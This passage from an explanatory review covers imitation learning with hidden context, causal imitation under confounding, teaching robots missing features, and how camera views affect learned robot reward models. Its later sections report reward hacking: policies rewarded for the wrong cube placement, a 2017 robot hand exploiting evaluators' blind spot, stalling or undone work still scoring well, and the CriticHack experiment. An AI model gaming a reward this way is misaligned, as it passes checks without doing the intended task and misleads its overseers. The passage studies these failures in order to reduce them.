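Unlike the horn and the tail light, which change from moment to moment, some hidden facts stay the same for a whole episode, such as the weight of a load or the speed a passenger wants. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show that a learner can often work these facts out from what happens during the episode, but ordinary imitation teaches it to misread the evidence.

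Their simplest example can be described as a row of five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner gets only a noisy signal after each press. Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is accurate 80% of the time.

The learner first presses a button at random, and the signal indicates that it is wrong. The probability that this button is correct should fall from 20% to about 6%. But in the demonstrations, an expert pressed the buttons, so any button in the history was probably correct. A learner that applies this pattern to its own history treats its random press as an expert's and arrives at a probability of 69%. If it presses the button again and gets another negative signal, the probability rises to 95%, because each press counts as stronger evidence for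 the button than the signal does against it.

Swamy and colleagues call this the latching effect. In their simulations, a learner that latched kept pressing its first button and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 presses. Developers of self-driving cars have similarly reported that systems with access to their past steering, braking and acceleration just repeated those actions.

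Small changes in the environment can determine whether this happens. If the signal in the example were accurate 99% of the time, the first negative signal would lower the learner's estimate to about 8%, and the learner would probably try another button. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in their simulations. They also found that cloning works in a wider range of conditions when the expert makes more mistakes, because an expert's press is then weaker evidence.

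The solution is to train on histories that the learner produced. In one method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation that came up, and these answers are added to the training data. The data then include histories full of wrong presses followed by the expert's choice of a different button, so training no longer teaches the learner to treat its own past actions as evidence. In the button task, learners trained this way matched the expert's performance whenever the signals carried any information.

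The general result compares the average reward per step of the expert and the learner in very long episodes. With on-policy training, in which the learner trains on its own behavior, the gap is at most H times the learner's eventual error in matching the expert, where H is the most reward that can be lost in recovering from one mistake. Early errors don't affect this bound because they are a negligible share of a long episode. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap is that large in some environments.

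They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could observe. In one task, the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding the last five steps of history made cloning worse but not DAgger, which eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

These guarantees hold only if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. A robot can press a few wrong buttons and try again, but a car can't find out by trial and error whether there is a cliff beside the road. The method also needs an expert who will answer questions during training, or a simulator in which the learner can practice.

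### Noise that even the expert cannot see

Recorded demonstrations can also be affected by factors that neither the teacher nor the learner knew about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses both these factors and those known only to the teacher. Its example is a program that learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which are missing from the data. The recorded prices also include operating costs that fluctuate after the experts have set their margins.

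They model each recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t,

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t is the visible state, u_t is what only the expert knows and e_t is the noise. Since the noise also affects the states, it creates false patterns. If high costs last for several weeks, then high prices follow high prices, and a program that clones the data learns to raise prices because they were high before.

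Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one time is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to that earlier point, written h_{t−k}, then contains no information about the current noise, but may still indicate the season. This makes it what economists call an instrument, a variable that helps predict the inputs without being linked to the noise. They look for a policy π that satisfies

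E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

The policy's actions must match the recorded ones on average for each possible older history. The algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones, then trains the policy to predict the recorded actions from the generated histories. Using generated histories removes the link between the recent history and the current noise.

In simulated ticket pricing, the method came closest to the expert's performance. Cloning did little better than acting at random, with or without access to the history, so the history alone did not help while the noise remained. The method also did best in three simulated running tasks. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older histories are less informative about the present. In the ticket task with noise lasting 20 steps, it did about as well as a method that removes the noise but does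 not account for what the expert knows.

This approach needs only a fixed set of demonstrations, but that doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' argument for on-policy training, because the two guarantees differ. Shao and colleagues bound the total loss by a quantity that grows with the square of the episode's length, so the bound on the average loss per step also grows as episodes get longer. More data can't reduce the part of the bound that comes from expert knowledge the history doesn't reveal. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, which Shao and colleagues warn is often untrue in healthcare, and that developers know an upper limit for k, which they generally can't verify from data.

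### Teaching the robot what it lacks

If a person can name what the robot is missing, teaching that feature directly may be easier than providing thousands more comparisons. Bobu and colleagues describe a form of input called a feature trace, which produces many comparisons at once. A person might, for example, guide the robot's arm from directly above a laptop to a spot far away from it. For any two points on the path, the earlier one is closer to the laptop, so 50 points give 1,225 comparisons.

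A robot can't be taught a missing feature until someone notices that it is missing. Bobu and colleagues point to methods that detect when a robot's features are inadequate, so that it can learn a new one instead of misinterpreting the person's guidance. They also suggest selecting a subset of the existing features when there are more than the robot needs.

In one experiment, a robot that learned its features one at a time from a person had about a third of the alignment error of a robot that used its raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the two robots had similar errors, so teaching a feature badly can cancel the benefit.

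Teachers can also adapt to what a robot can't represent if they find out about it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates where it expects the object to go, for example by looking at a bin. It moves more slowly when it is less certain.

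In simulations with artificial teachers, some robots lacked a feature that the sorting rule depended on, so they could never learn the task. Feedback didn't change that, but it let teachers judge the robot's performance accurately, while teachers without feedback overestimated it considerably. A teacher that explicitly considered several possible sets of features could also work out which feature the robot lacked, as long as the robot's actual set was among them.

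Huang and colleagues then tested the feedback on people in two studies, one with 87 online participants and virtual learners and the other with a physical robot. The feedback could improve people's estimates of what the learner understood, change their choice of examples and raise the learner's accuracy. Some people mistook the robot's gaze for a simple acknowledgment, and the gaze worked better when people knew what it meant.

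Labelers in RLHF usually get no such feedback. A labeler who watched the feeding robot could reject every spill without finding out that the reward model had no data about food. A labeler who knew this could favor clips in which the robot held the spoon level, since the reward model did receive the spoon's orientation. But that would teach a substitute for the real goal, and a policy could learn to hold an empty spoon level. Adding the food data is better when a sensor for it exists.

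### Reward models that watch through cameras

Many recent robot reward models take video and a written instruction as input instead of hand-picked measurements. Designers no longer have to list every relevant feature, but the score depends on where the camera is.

Correct labels don't remove this dependence. A cube stacked on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. Suppose stacking the cube counts as 1, full progress, and placing it behind counts as 0.5, and the two cases are equally common in the training data. If the reward model's camera can't distinguish them, the model learns to predict 0.75 for both, even if the labelers walked around the table and labeled every case correctly. A policy then gets the same reward for putting the cube behind as for stacking it. Here only the reward model has the blind spot, whereas the 2017 robot hand exploited one that the evaluators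 had.

The camera's viewpoint can affect how well a model judges a robot's progress. *ROVER* (2025) compared methods that estimate progress from video, all of which did best with a camera on the robot's wrist. They did worse with fixed cameras to the left or right, probably because the arm sometimes hid the object or the gripper. *MARVL* (2026) switched between cameras every five steps while a simulated robot performed a task perfectly. The reward from an unmodified vision-language model swung sharply with each switch, although the robot was making steady progress. Fine-tuning the part of the model that processes images kept the reward consistent.

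The most detailed figures come from *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which adapted an existing reward model, Robometer, to four simulated tasks and tested it with 17 camera positions. The simulator supplied the true progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error, first with one camera at an angle similar to those used in training, then with one camera at an unfamiliar angle far to the side. In the last two columns, the model also had a second camera in a fixed, standard position.

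| Task | One camera, familiar angle | One camera, far angle | Far angle plus second camera, averaged | Far angle plus second camera, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

The unfamiliar camera angle roughly doubled the error for pushing a cube and inserting a peg but made no difference for the other two tasks. A reward model tested on only one task could therefore seem robust to camera position when it isn't.

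How the system combines two cameras mattered more than the camera angle. One method, averaging, scores each video separately and takes the mean. In the cube example, the blocked camera's video scores 0.75 in both cases, while a clear view scores 1 or 0.5. The averages are 0.875 and 0.625, so half of the blocked camera's error remains. A model that processes both images together can rely on the clear one. Across all the camera groups, joint processing reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. On a real robot with one fixed and one wrist camera, the reduction was about 21%.

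The joint model had another advantage in this comparison because it also received the position and direction of each camera. Tu and colleagues tested that information separately, using a single camera on a cube-picking task, and found that it reduced the error by about 21% when the camera's field of view changed. They note that it can help a model interpret an image but can't recover anything missing from it. Their models also needed separate training for each task, with progress labels from the simulator.

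Success detectors and progress models have a further weakness that a better view doesn't fix. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed by up to three cameras. They assembled four kinds of difficult case:

- The robot makes the right movement, but it has no effect.
- The robot puts the object in the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
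- The robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the matter.

The best evaluators ranked complete recordings well enough to select good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, and tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task. This is partly because later moments in a successful demonstration usually show more progress, so an evaluator can do well in training and testing by giving later moments higher scores. Like joint speed for the reaching arm, elapsed time correlates with success in the training data, so a policy that stalls or undoes its work can still receive rising scores.

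Liang and colleagues conclude that how accurate a reward model must be depends on its use. To choose the best of several finished recordings, the model only has to rank them correctly. Training a policy on the model's scores at every step requires more accuracy, because training will favor behavior that the model scores too highly. They cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which optimizing a policy against a fixed learned reward raised both the policy's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

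None of the 27 evaluators indicated when the decisive view was missing, although the human contractors in 2017 could answer "can't tell." A reward model that returns a confident score for a blocked view gives the policy a reward based on a guess. Some developers have begun to add an option for insufficient views. ProgressLM, one of the models in the survey, can output that the images aren't enough to judge progress. A training system could then check another camera or leave that moment out.
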